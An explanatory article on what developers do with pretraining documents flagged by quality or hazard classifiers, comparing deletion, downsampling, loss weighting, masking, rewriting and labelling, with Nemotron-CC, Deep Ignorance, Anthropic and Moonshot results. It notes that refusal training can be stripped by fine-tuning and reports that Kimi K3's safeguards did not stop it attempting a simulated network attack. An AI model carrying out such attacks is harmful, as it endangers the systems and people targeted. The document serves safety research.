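# Dropping, downweighting or rewriting training documents that a classifier has flagged

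## What can be done with a flagged document

A pretraining corpus is the text on which a developer first trains a large language model. It usually runs to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them from the web. Before training, developers commonly score every document with a small model that takes little compute to run. This corpus classifier may score quality, meaning roughly whether a page is worth learning from. It may also score hazard, meaning whether a page could help teach a model a dangerous capability, such as making a biological weapon. A document is flagged if its score passes a chosen cut-off, and the developer then has to decide what to do with it.

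The simplest option is to delete the document. For low-quality text, some developers use milder treatments, such as showing the model a page less often or having a language model rewrite it. Researchers disagree about whether those treatments also suit hazardous documents. They disagree about how little dangerous text a model can learn from, whether a model must see harmful material to handle it well, and how far a hazard score can be trusted.

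### From a web crawl to a score

Most developers keep the make-up of their corpora secret. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) published theirs in *The FineWeb Datasets*, along with the steps that produced it. They began with 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected copies of websites since 2007. They extracted the readable text, removed adult sites, pages not in English, near-duplicates and pages with signs of junk, such as few lines ending in punctuation, and finished with 15 trillion tokens. A model trains on such text by predicting each token from the ones before it, and each error leads to a slight adjustment of the model, which is how a page about distillation teaches it something about distillation.

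A dataset of 15 trillion tokens is too large for people to read and too expensive to label with a large language model. *LittleLearner* (2026), a project that limits training text to primary-school material, estimates that labelling a 1.3-trillion-token part of FineWeb with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about 46 million dollars. Developers therefore use distillation, in which a large model judges a sample and a small model learns to imitate its judgments.

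Penedo and colleagues wanted to find educational pages. They asked Llama 3 70B, a large open model from Meta, to rate 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5, adding up points criterion by criterion. Then they took an existing embedding model, which turns a page $x$ into a list of numbers $e(x)$ that roughly captures its content, and used 410,000 of the ratings to fit a linear regression

$$s(x) = a \cdot e(x) + b$$

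so that $s(x)$ came as close as possible to Llama's rating. The other 50,000 pages served as a check. Scoring the whole corpus this way took 6,000 hours on H100 chips, a fraction of the 80,000 hours that the team spent on trial models.

Developers have to set a score threshold for keeping documents, and their choice can greatly change how much data remains. Penedo and colleagues kept pages that scored 3 or more on a six-point scale, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. *GneissWeb* (2025) notes that a threshold of 2 with the same classifier leaves 5.4 trillion. The team picked 3 because models trained on the resulting data did best across their benchmarks, but a developer with other aims could reasonably have picked 2.

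The small model also learns the large one's mistakes. Penedo and colleagues treated Llama's ratings as correct when they measured their classifier's accuracy, so the figure measures agreement with Llama. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), a critique of these classifiers, used human raters instead of Llama and found that they scored pages 0.77 points lower on average. The researchers had chosen pages whose score shifted most after a change of style, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

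In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used classifiers to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A large model with written instructions did best on their test documents but was too expensive to run over the corpus, so they used a much smaller model to scan it. They removed every document that scored above a threshold, which they could adjust to trade safety against usefulness.

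### The treatments, from deletion to a label

A hazard classifier might flag a chemistry department's web page on purifying solvents. Eleven of the page's twelve paragraphs are ordinary teaching material. The seventh describes how veldrine, a fictional compound, gives off a poisonous gas when heated with salt to 80 degrees.

If the developer *drops* the page, the model sees neither the veldrine paragraph nor the other eleven. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) treated text on dangerous biology this way. In the fuller version of its filter, a classifier scores each document that contains two or more terms from a keyword list, and documents that score too high are dropped whole.

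*Downsampling* means keeping each flagged document with a probability below one, or repeating it less often than others. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes data selection as a function that gives each document a number and a mechanism that uses the number to make a decision, such as how many times to repeat the document. At a keeping rate of one in ten, the veldrine page has a 10% chance of entering the corpus with its recipe intact.

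*Loss weighting* keeps the page and turns down its influence. The loss is the measure of how badly the model predicted the text, and training consists of changing the model so as to lower it. With a weight of 0.1, the model reads all twelve paragraphs about veldrine and solvents but adjusts itself a tenth as much as it otherwise would. Written out for documents $d$ made of tokens $x_{d,t}$, the loss is

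$$L = -\sum_d w_d \sum_t m_{d,t} \, \log p(x_{d,t} \mid x_{d,<t})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In ordinary training every $w$ and every $m$ equals 1. Dropping a document sets its $w_d$ to 0, loss weighting sets it somewhere between 0 and 1, and downsampling draws lots between 0 and 1. A keeping rate of 0.1 and a weight of 0.1 therefore push the model equally hard on average, though the weighted page still costs a full page's worth of computing. One can even go below zero. *DETER* (2026), tested on medical text as a harmless stand-in, adds training updates that push the model away from predicting the unwanted material.

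The factor $m$ applies to treatments that act on part of a document. Under *loss masking*, the developer sets $m$ to 0 for the tokens of the veldrine paragraph. The model is not trained to predict those tokens, but still reads them as context for the eighth paragraph. *Redaction* replaces the veldrine paragraph with a placeholder. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried both methods, with medicine as the forget domain (the subject the model should not learn) and neighbouring fields such as biology as the retain domain (what it should still learn). They note that masking keeps the text coherent, but the model may still form some representation of the masked words because it reads them as context. A placeholder prevents this but leaves a gap in the text. Developers already use redaction for other purposes. The *Beam Model Technical Report*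 (2026) describes automated filters that detect, remove or redact content, mainly personal data and sexual material, with detectors tailored to individual harms reserved for later training data.

*Rewriting* can take two forms. Rephrasing restates a document in another style and keeps its information, so the veldrine paragraph would become encyclopaedic prose that still includes the salt and the 80 degrees. Recontextualisation rewrites a harmful document so that it explains the harm. The new veldrine paragraph might say that some compounds release poisonous gas when heated and that accidents have happened, and explain why laboratories keep these compounds locked up. Whether it still gives the temperature depends on the instructions and on how well the rewriting model follows them. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to recontextualise documents at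 scale. In one of its examples, a bare web page showing a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why it is painful.

The mildest option is to *keep the page with a label*. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, put a special token before each hazardous sentence and continue training as usual. The veldrine sentence would stay word for word after its token. They then teach the model to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and refuse when it is absent. The token is never present in public use. Chen and colleagues object that a model trained on labelled text still acquires the harmful knowledge, which a determined user may extract. Lee and colleagues accept that the model acquires this knowledge, but they find it useful. In their experiments, models that knew more of the hazardous material were better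 at distinguishing questions to refuse from questions to answer. Their method assumes that the developer keeps the model's weights private, since anyone who has the weights can supply the token.

The order of severity is only approximate. For example, a model learns less about veldrine from a recontextualised page that leaves out the salt and the temperature than from a page that downsampling happens to keep.

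### Bad form and dangerous content

Several of these treatments come from work on data quality, where they are easy to justify. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) rephrases its lowest-scoring web pages to remove noise and errors while keeping the information they contain. For example, a page about the boiling points of solvents that is full of menu text and broken sentences becomes more useful when it is cleaned up, while deleting it would lose the information about solvents.

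A hazardous document is dangerous because of the information it contains. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading *true* information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. If the veldrine page were badly garbled, with a digit missing from the temperature, its errors would offer some protection, and a rephrasing that corrected them would make the page more dangerous. A treatment that meets the standard of Su and colleagues, keeping the useful information and removing the noise, therefore leaves the hazard in place. A low quality score also can't substitute for a high hazard score, because a hazardous document, such as a laboratory protocol for altering a virus, may be accurate and well written.

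Hazardous documents also differ from toxic ones, and treating both as "harmful" text causes much of the confusion in this field. A toxic document is offensive or abusive in manner, and the harm comes from the model imitating it. An inoffensive journal article on making a pathogen more transmissible may be far more dangerous than a racist rant, because it teaches a technique. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the two respond differently to filtering because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of training documents, and removing those documents can remove the knowledge, whereas a tendency such as toxicity can emerge without precise knowledge. They offer this hypothesis to reconcile their results with those of Maini and colleagues, and it still needs a direct test.

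The measurements differ too. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. Maini and colleagues mainly report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. This rate measures behaviour rather than knowledge. A model that refuses every question about veldrine may still have learned the recipe, and one that complies may get the temperature wrong.

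Classifiers do not always separate documents that do harm by what they teach from other harmful documents. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label web pages as safe, topical or toxic, and trained a small model on those labels. Topical pages, such as a history of riots or a guide to suicide prevention, discuss a harm neutrally, and giving them their own class keeps a filter from deleting them along with abuse. But the toxic class includes both hate speech and detailed guides to financial fraud. A developer who handles every document in that class the same way applies one treatment to two different problems.

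### Why most flags are false

Hazardous documents are rare, so even a good classifier can flag more harmless documents than hazardous ones. For example, a hypothetical corpus might contain 10 million documents, 10,000 of them hazardous. A classifier with 95% recall would flag 95% of the hazardous documents, and with a 1% false-positive rate it would also flag 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
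|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hazardous | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 109,400 | 9,890,600 | 10,000,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged documents that are truly hazardous, is 9,500 out of 109,400, or about 9%. More than ten harmless pages go into the bin for every hazardous one. In general, with a share $\pi$ of hazardous documents, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$,

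$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

and when $\pi$ is tiny the second term in the denominator swamps the first. The same error rates look much better on commoner material. Mendu and colleagues estimate that toxic pages make up 2.1 to 4.1% of the web corpora they examined; at 3%, the classifier in the example would have a precision of about 75%. Experience with toxicity filters is therefore a poor guide to how many innocent pages a hazard filter will catch.

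This is why deleting everything flagged looks wasteful. False flags do not fall at random, since lectures on virology look like weapons text more often than film reviews do. A developer with trillions of tokens could arguably spare 109,400 documents, which are only 1.1% of the corpus, but the loss would be uneven across subjects. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering did most of its damage in chemistry and biology, where a developer would want to preserve the harmless material.

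Raising the threshold would reduce false flags but miss more hazardous documents. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter because they were more concerned about hazardous documents getting through. In the example, the classifier misses 500 hazardous documents, which reach the model unchanged under any treatment because treatments apply only to flagged documents. Those 500 set the minimum residue, the hazardous information still in the training data after treatment. Deletion leaves only that minimum. A gentler treatment can at best match it, and usually leaves in some of the hazardous information from the 9,500 caught documents, but it also keeps some of the content of the 99,900 harmless documents that were flagged.

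## How Nemotron-CC sorts documents and rephrases the worst

Developers began to move away from deleting low-quality text because filtering left them with too little to train on. When NVIDIA published Nemotron-CC in December 2024, the leading open web corpora were DCLM and the educational pages that Penedo and colleagues had selected, both from that year. The filters behind both had removed around 90% of the text. Su and colleagues add that about 80% of what remained was near-duplicates, which left roughly 1 trillion distinct tokens in DCLM and 0.2 trillion in the educational corpus. Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 models on 15 trillion tokens. Training that long on DCLM's distinct text alone would take 15 passes, or epochs, and Muennighoff and colleagues had found that repeated text loses value after about four.

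NVIDIA therefore wanted to keep much more of the web without making the model worse.

### Three classifiers and twenty buckets

Su and colleagues took English pages from 99 snapshots of Common Crawl, removed duplicates and scored the rest with three classifiers. Two follow the recipe of Penedo and colleagues but use ratings from different large models, Mixtral 8x22B for one and NVIDIA's Nemotron-340B for the other. The third comes from DCLM and was trained to recognise text that resembles instruction data or popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

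Nemotron-CC uses three classifiers because classifiers differ greatly in which documents they rate as good. In one snapshot, at least one of two classifiers, Penedo and colleagues' and DCLM's, marked 11.4 million documents as high quality, but both marked only 10% of those. A developer who used either one alone would discard many pages that the other would keep.

Raw scores from different classifiers are hard to compare, so the team compared ranks. For each classifier they sorted all documents by score and cut the ranking into 20 buckets of about 5% each, numbered from 0 (worst) to 19 (best). A document $d$ then received the highest of its three bucket numbers:

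$$b(d) = \max\big(b_1(d),\, b_2(d),\, b_3(d)\big)$$

Each page takes the highest of its three classifier ranks, so it stays near the bottom only if all three classifiers rank it low. This makes the final buckets unequal. The top bucket would hold 5% of the documents if the three rankings were identical, and $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%, if they were independent. It actually holds 12.6% of the tokens. Buckets 0 to 6, the lowest, cover 35% of each classifier's ranking but hold only 9.2% of the tokens in the final sorting.

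In a trial on 13 snapshots, 25% of the text counted as high quality when the classifiers were combined, compared with 8% to 14% for single classifiers. Models trained on the larger selection did slightly better on average than models trained on any of the smaller ones.

The buckets are based only on classifier scores, so Su and colleagues tested how much each one helped a model. They started with a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that had already trained on 900 billion tokens, and continued its training for another 50 billion tokens in a separate run for each bucket. The bucket being tested supplied 34% of the new text, and the usual mixture supplied the rest. They then compared the results on a set of benchmarks and grouped the 20 buckets into five tiers.

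| Tier | Buckets | Tokens (billions) | Share | Treatment |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| High | 19 | 553 | 12.6% | Keep, and add five kinds of rewrite |
| Medium-high | 18 | 504 | 11.5% | Keep |
| Medium | 12–17 | 2,023 | 46.2% | Keep |
| Medium-low | 7–11 | 894 | 20.4% | Keep |
| Low | 0–6 | 402 | 9.2% | Rephrase in Wikipedia style |

Bucket 19 was far better than any other, but buckets 12 to 18 differed only slightly, so there is little evidence for the boundary between medium-high and medium. The team had time to try only one way of combining and grouping the scores.

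### What the rewriting model does

Su and colleagues read samples from each tier and found more noise and errors in the low-scoring pages and mostly good writing in the high-scoring ones. They decided to clean up the low-scoring pages and generate more text from the high-scoring ones. For both jobs they used Mistral NeMo 12B, a fairly small model, because restating a text requires little knowledge beyond what the text contains.

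The team had noticed that the model oversimplified long passages, so they split each low-tier document into segments short enough to fit within 512 tokens along with the prompt. A single prompt asks for a paraphrase in the kind of English found on Wikipedia. They discarded outputs shorter than 50 tokens and joined the rest back into one document. This process turned about 403 billion tokens into 336 billion.

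The model also rewrites high-tier pages in the style of Wikipedia, and it processes them in four other ways. It writes question-and-answer pairs about the facts in a passage, condenses the passage, extracts its knowledge as textbook prose, and lists its key facts. This produced 1.5 trillion tokens from 451 billion. A long training run can then include a good page's facts in several forms instead of repeating the same page.

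The team did not rewrite documents in the three middle tiers because they ran out of time and computing power. They had no evidence that rewriting would fail there, and they suggest trying it.

The released dataset also keeps its worst pages. It contains 4.4 trillion tokens of original text, the total of all five tiers, plus 1.9 trillion tokens of rewrites. Anyone who trains on all of it trains on both the bad pages and their paraphrases. NVIDIA did not do this in its longest run, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. That run used medium, medium-high and high-tier text in its first phase and only high-tier text in its second, so it included no rephrased low-tier text. The model scored 70.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic and professional subjects, against 65.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, though the two were only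 half a point apart on the ten-task average.

### The test of rephrasing bad pages

The evidence for rephrasing the low tier comes from a smaller experiment, in which Su and colleagues trained four 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each and varied only the web text from model to model.

| Web text | Average of ten tasks | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|
| Includes low-quality pages as found | 52.5 | 48.2 |
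| Same, with the low-quality pages rephrased | 54.0 | 47.1 |
| High-quality pages repeated eight times, fewer others | 55.8 | 53.4 |
| Same, with four of the repeats swapped for rewrites | 56.7 | 53.6 |

Rephrasing the bad pages raised the average by 1.5 points. Most of the gain came from school science and common-sense questions; the score on the easier of two science tests rose from 67.7 to 71.3. MMLU fell by 1.1 points. Su and colleagues think the rewriting model may have caused the slight drops on some tasks by introducing misinformation. They did not check whether the rewrites were accurate or faithful to the originals, so this remains a guess. They trained only one model on each mixture, so a one-point drop could also be due to chance.

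The experiment compares rephrased pages with untouched ones, but it has no model trained with the low-quality pages deleted, so it doesn't directly compare deletion with rephrasing. The third row comes closest. It has less low- and medium-quality text and more copies of the good pages, and it beats the rephrased mixture by 1.8 points. Over 1 trillion tokens, a developer seems to do better by selecting good text than by rephrasing bad text, though rephrasing becomes attractive once the good text runs out.

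### When rephrasing helps

Su and colleagues took their Wikipedia prompt from WRAP, which Maini, Seto and colleagues introduced in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024). Maini's team had a 7-billion-parameter model restate pages from C4, an older and noisier web corpus, in four ways: simply enough for a toddler, in terse and abstruse language, in the style of Wikipedia, and as questions and answers. Training on an equal mix of rewrites and originals was about three times faster. The team attributed the gain to cleaner writing and a style closer to the tests, since rephrasing adds no new knowledge.

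Their result on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, complicates that explanation. A model trained only on rewrites scored 44.0, while models trained on the original pages scored about 34. Maini and colleagues suspect that the rewriting model corrected misconceptions while rewriting, which would mean that some of its own knowledge got into the text.

REWIRE, the method in *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025), has a 70-billion-parameter model work out a page's purpose, plan how to achieve it better, and write an improved version. The method deliberately lets the model fill gaps it finds in the original. A classifier then scores the rewrites, and the method drops all but the top 10%. Adding the remaining rewrites to the best original text raised the average score across 22 tasks by 1.0 point for a model with 1 billion parameters, 1.3 points at 3 billion and 2.5 points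 at 7 billion. About 82% of the added text came from pages that a quality filter would normally discard.

For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues added Nemotron-CC's Wikipedia-style paraphrases of lower-quality pages. At 1 billion parameters, the average fell slightly, from 28.9 to 28.5. At 3 billion, it went from 36.2 to either 36.0 or 36.8, depending on the proportions. Simply paraphrasing poor pages achieved little, and REWIRE's better results may be partly due to information its 70-billion-parameter model had learned in training. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their rewriter can add knowledge and may also add falsehoods, although their own tests showed an improvement in factual accuracy.

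Whether poor pages are worth rephrasing is still disputed. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, describes an experiment that kept good web pages as half of the training text and varied the other half. A small model averaged 45.6 when the other half was ordinary web pages. Rephrasing this poorer text raised the average to 48.6. Replacing it with rephrased versions of the good pages raised the average slightly more, to 49.2, even though the model was already training on the originals.

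*Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) found a much wider gap in Portuguese. Rewriting improved a 7-billion-parameter model by 3.4 points when the source pages were good but by only 0.5 when they were poor, though the pattern was weak at 1.1 billion parameters. *From Data to Device* (2026), however, describes a German model trained only on rephrased versions of pages that a classifier had judged educationally weak. It did about as well as models trained on pages with better original scores.

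In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation. They found that the prompt matters most, and that the quality of the source page matters little if the developer mixes the rewrites with strong original text. They tested the prompts of Nemotron-CC, REWIRE and BeyondWeb under the same conditions, with good pages as the source. Wikipedia-style paraphrase, the style NVIDIA chose for its worst pages, was one of the less useful. It scored 13.14, better than the source pages alone (11.82) but worse than plain DCLM text (13.77). Question-and-answer pairs scored 14.58, and worked mathematics problems made from the pages scored 15.31. The size of the rewriting model made little difference above 1 billion parameters, except with the more complicated REWIRE prompt.

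Rewrites also work better as a supplement than as a replacement. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a Meta study of more than 1,000 models, found that training on rephrased text alone was no faster than on web text. A mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when the data budget was large. Using rewrites alone may do little harm if the source pages are good. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on Nemotron-CC's synthetic text averaged 60.6, against 61.3 for high-quality originals plus question-and-answer pairs.

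### Towards more faithful rewriting

Su and colleagues did not establish how much of a page's content survives rewriting, which Yu and Xiong (2025) measured in *RePro*. They identified the key points of each of 30,000 pages and counted how many the rewrite supported, omitted or contradicted. Then they trained small rewriting models, of 1 and 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. One reward was for higher quality, and three were for faithfulness: keeping the meaning, keeping the structure, and not growing much longer than the original.

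Yu and Xiong's rewrites supported 95% of the key points and cut omissions by up to 92% compared with WRAP and REWIRE. The faithful text also trained better models. Removing the faithfulness rewards lowered the average score of a 400-million-parameter model from 21.7 to 19.5. At 2.8 billion parameters, training on original text plus WRAP-style rewrites gave a score of 34.0, against 35.4 for original text alone. Yu and Xiong attribute this to limited variety and poorer preservation of the original text. A developer who cares only about quality therefore has good reason to want a rewriter that loses as little of the original as possible.

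Developers continue to use rephrased text on a large scale. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) came with a further 2.5 trillion tokens of English web data, a mixture of new pages, rephrased text and translations. Developers who reuse the original Nemotron-CC can choose among its tiers and drop a whole one, so sorting text this way does not prevent its deletion. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists two passes over the question-and-answer pairs made from high-tier pages and zero weight for a block of 2,023 billion tokens, exactly the size of the medium tier.

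### What a hazard filter could borrow

A hazard filter could use the same basic design. A developer could rank documents by hazard score, divide the ranking into buckets and treat each bucket differently. For example, the developer might delete the most hazardous pages and train on those in the next bucket less often or in rewritten form. Taking the maximum of several classifiers would also make sense for a developer worried about missing hazardous pages, because a page that only the chemical-weapons classifier ranks high would still end up near the top. However, this would also produce more false flags.

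Buckets of 5% would be much too coarse for sorting pages by hazard. In the earlier example of 10 million documents with 10,000 hazardous ones, the top bucket would hold 500,000 documents. Even if it caught every hazardous page, 98% of its contents would be harmless. Equal slices are reasonable for quality, which varies across the whole web, but hazard is concentrated in a tiny fraction of pages, and a developer would have to make the divisions within that fraction.

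Sorting documents by hazard would also require a different way of checking NVIDIA's tiers. Su and colleagues trained a model on each bucket to see how much the bucket helped. To check for hazard, a developer would train a model on the most dangerous pages and test how much it had learned. The developer might prefer to use a harmless stand-in for those pages, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine.

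The instructions to the rewriting model are the part of Nemotron-CC least suited to hazardous pages. NVIDIA tells the model to preserve important values, factual details and technical terms when distilling a page, and not to alter details when extracting knowledge. The Wikipedia prompt for low-tier pages has no such rule, but it is a request for a paraphrase, which would normally keep the veldrine recipe. A careless paraphrase might lose the temperature, but a developer could not count on that. A rewriter for hazardous pages would need instructions to remove or alter the dangerous details. A developer could test it with Yu and Xiong's count of surviving key points, aiming for a low count of the dangerous ones.

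## The case for removing the whole document

If a developer deletes the veldrine page, none of it reaches the model, so the developer doesn't have to check that the salt and the temperature are gone, as they would after a rewrite.

Deleting every flagged document also leaves the least hazardous material possible with a given classifier. In the earlier example of 10 million documents, only the 500 hazardous ones that the classifier missed would remain. Keeping one flagged document in ten would let through about 950 more, almost tripling the total.

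Deletion is also the easiest treatment for an outsider to audit. An auditor with access to the training corpus can run the same classifier again and count any document above the threshold as a failure. Rewritten pages are meant to stay in the corpus, so the auditor would have to judge whether each one still teaches the recipe. The audit would still miss the 500 documents that the filter missed, because it uses the same classifier. Few developers let outsiders inspect their training data, however. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result.

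The main argument for deletion is that people can undo a model's safety training after its release. Developers usually make a model safe by training it to refuse, which leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. Anyone who can change the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of examples. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, were enough. The problem is worst for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter and the developer can never recall. If deletion keeps such a model from learning the dangerous knowledge, an attacker has to teach it that knowledge as well as remove any refusals.

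### Models that never read the dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tested this argument by training models from scratch with and without the dangerous text. They used WMDP-Bio as a safe stand-in for weapons knowledge. It is a public set of multiple-choice questions with four options each, written by experts about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. It comes with 24,453 documents on the same topics.

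They had Llama 3.3 70B extract key terms from those documents to make their keyword list. About 91% of the corpus contained too few of the terms to need further checking. For the rest, they trained ModernBERT-Large, a small model suited to classifying text, on 198,184 examples of weapons-related biology, ordinary biology and general text. Because the keyword check had cleared most of the corpus, the classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training a model did.

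The team compared an unfiltered language model with two filtered ones, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM, then on 50 billion tokens richer in instructions and specialist material, a final phase often called mid-training.

| Model | Web documents removed | Mid-training documents removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 0% | 0% |
| Strong filter: keywords only | 8.42% | 9.36% |
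| Weak filter: keywords, with the classifier added in mid-training | 8.42% | 4.96% |

For both filtered models, the team removed web pages using only the keyword list. They applied the classifier only to the second model's mid-training text, where it cleared nearly half of the documents that the keywords had flagged. Removing one web page in twelve is a lot for such rare material, but the team had chosen to over-filter.

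A model can get 46% of WMDP-Bio questions right by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random. To fix this, the team threw out every question that three other language models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the choices together, and measured the probability it gave each answer separately.

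On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a method that adjusts a trained model so that harmful text disrupts its internal activity. The team found no overall loss on the 53 MMLU subjects outside biology or on tests of common sense and reading.

These results probably overstate slightly how well the filter works. Its keywords came from the documents that accompany the test, so it targeted exactly the topics being tested. A developer worried about real weapons would have to choose keywords without such a guide.

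To simulate an attack, the team then fine-tuned each model on the same weapons-related documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the material but still performed well below the unfiltered model. They withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected only by post-training safeguards. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous topics.

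The 10,000-step attack was fairly small. It took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, and its text amounted to less than 0.06% of the models' original training text. A richer attacker could continue for much longer, but would first have to collect the right documents. That isn't necessary for breaking a safeguard that fails after further training on Wikipedia text.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on deletion by training models on false information. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the weapons-related documents in two ways. One version had errors that non-experts would miss, and the other changed the text drastically and filled it with school-level cell biology. Models given these documents in mid-training seemed to learn the real material slightly more slowly under attack. However, fine-tuning filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores on the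 dangerous topics. The team suspects that text resembling biology made the models better at guessing. They found no convincing evidence that adding the false documents worked better than deletion alone.

### A third less knowledge at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues, whose filter covered more than biology, compared six ways of scoring documents, some of them variants of one another. The method that needed the least computation counted names from a list of dangerous terms. Another used pairs of neighbouring words. A third trained or prompted a model with hazardous text and flagged any document which that model predicted much better than an ordinary model did. The others gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet written rules to apply, or fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled examples.

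The team had no labelled documents to test these classifiers on, so they used Sonnet's answers to WMDP questions as the harmful documents and its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions as the harmless ones. Sonnet with written rules had an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), only slightly higher than the small fine-tuned model's 0.94.

The ranking did not carry over to real training text. When the team added Sonnet as a second step after the small model, the filter did not reduce the trained model's dangerous knowledge and slightly raised the model's score. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because real web pages differ from the answers Sonnet had written. They used the small model alone for their final filter.

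They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of documents for each. Filtering lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. The drop is only 2.9 percentage points, yet the team calls it a 33% reduction, because a model that knows nothing would still get 25% by guessing among four choices. They therefore compare how far each model scored above 25%:

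$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

The filtered model kept about 67% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. This is a fair way to compare them if a model can answer some of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. The unfiltered model's score of 33.7% then means that it can answer 11.6% of the questions without guessing, and the filtered model's score of 30.8% means that it can answer 7.7%, which is a third fewer.

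The 33% figure is rough. Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points, and if both were off by that much in opposite directions, the true reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41%. The unfiltered model also had very little knowledge to begin with, so the result is weak evidence about a large model that could answer most of the questions.

At the threshold they chose, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or ordinary chemistry and biology. They left fine-tuning attacks to future work.

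The filter that Chen and colleagues built at Anthropic had a much smaller effect than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which reduced models to chance on the harder test. The two teams used different models and tests, so the gap has several possible causes. One may be that Anthropic's filter targeted pages that were themselves harmful, whereas a keyword list catches almost anything that discusses the subject, including many harmless pages from which a model could piece together the same facts.

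### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

In October 2026 Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, removed flagged documents from the training data of a model near the frontier. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the company's open-weight Kimi K3 with far more reinforcement learning. K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, roughly 400 times as many as the models O'Brien's team trained.

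Moonshot noticed that its model was getting steadily better at breaking into software. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a summary of the company's announcement, reports that Moonshot traced the skill to security material that had got into the mid-training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement-learning environments, where a model earns rewards on practice tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. According to the Indian Express, the company said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would push the limits of what any model can do in hacking.

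Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%.

| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
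|---|---:|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for K3 and for DeepSeek's rival open-weights model. Blind guessing almost never succeeds on such tasks, so these scores need no correction like Anthropic's. The removals doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the extra training had raised the score by 57 points over K3, and the removals reversed only about a sixth of that gain.

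Moonshot defends K3.1 Pro by comparing it with other models. If DeepSeek's model really is better at hacking, K3.1 Pro gives attackers little that they could not already download. Moonshot says it also trails closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open models help defenders inspect old software that seldom gets a security review.

These figures come from Moonshot, and press reports at the launch noted that nobody had verified them independently. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported the release of the weights in early November, which lets outsiders run their own tests. Government testers in the United States and Britain had already examined the older K3. NIST, the US standards agency, published their finding that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with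 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

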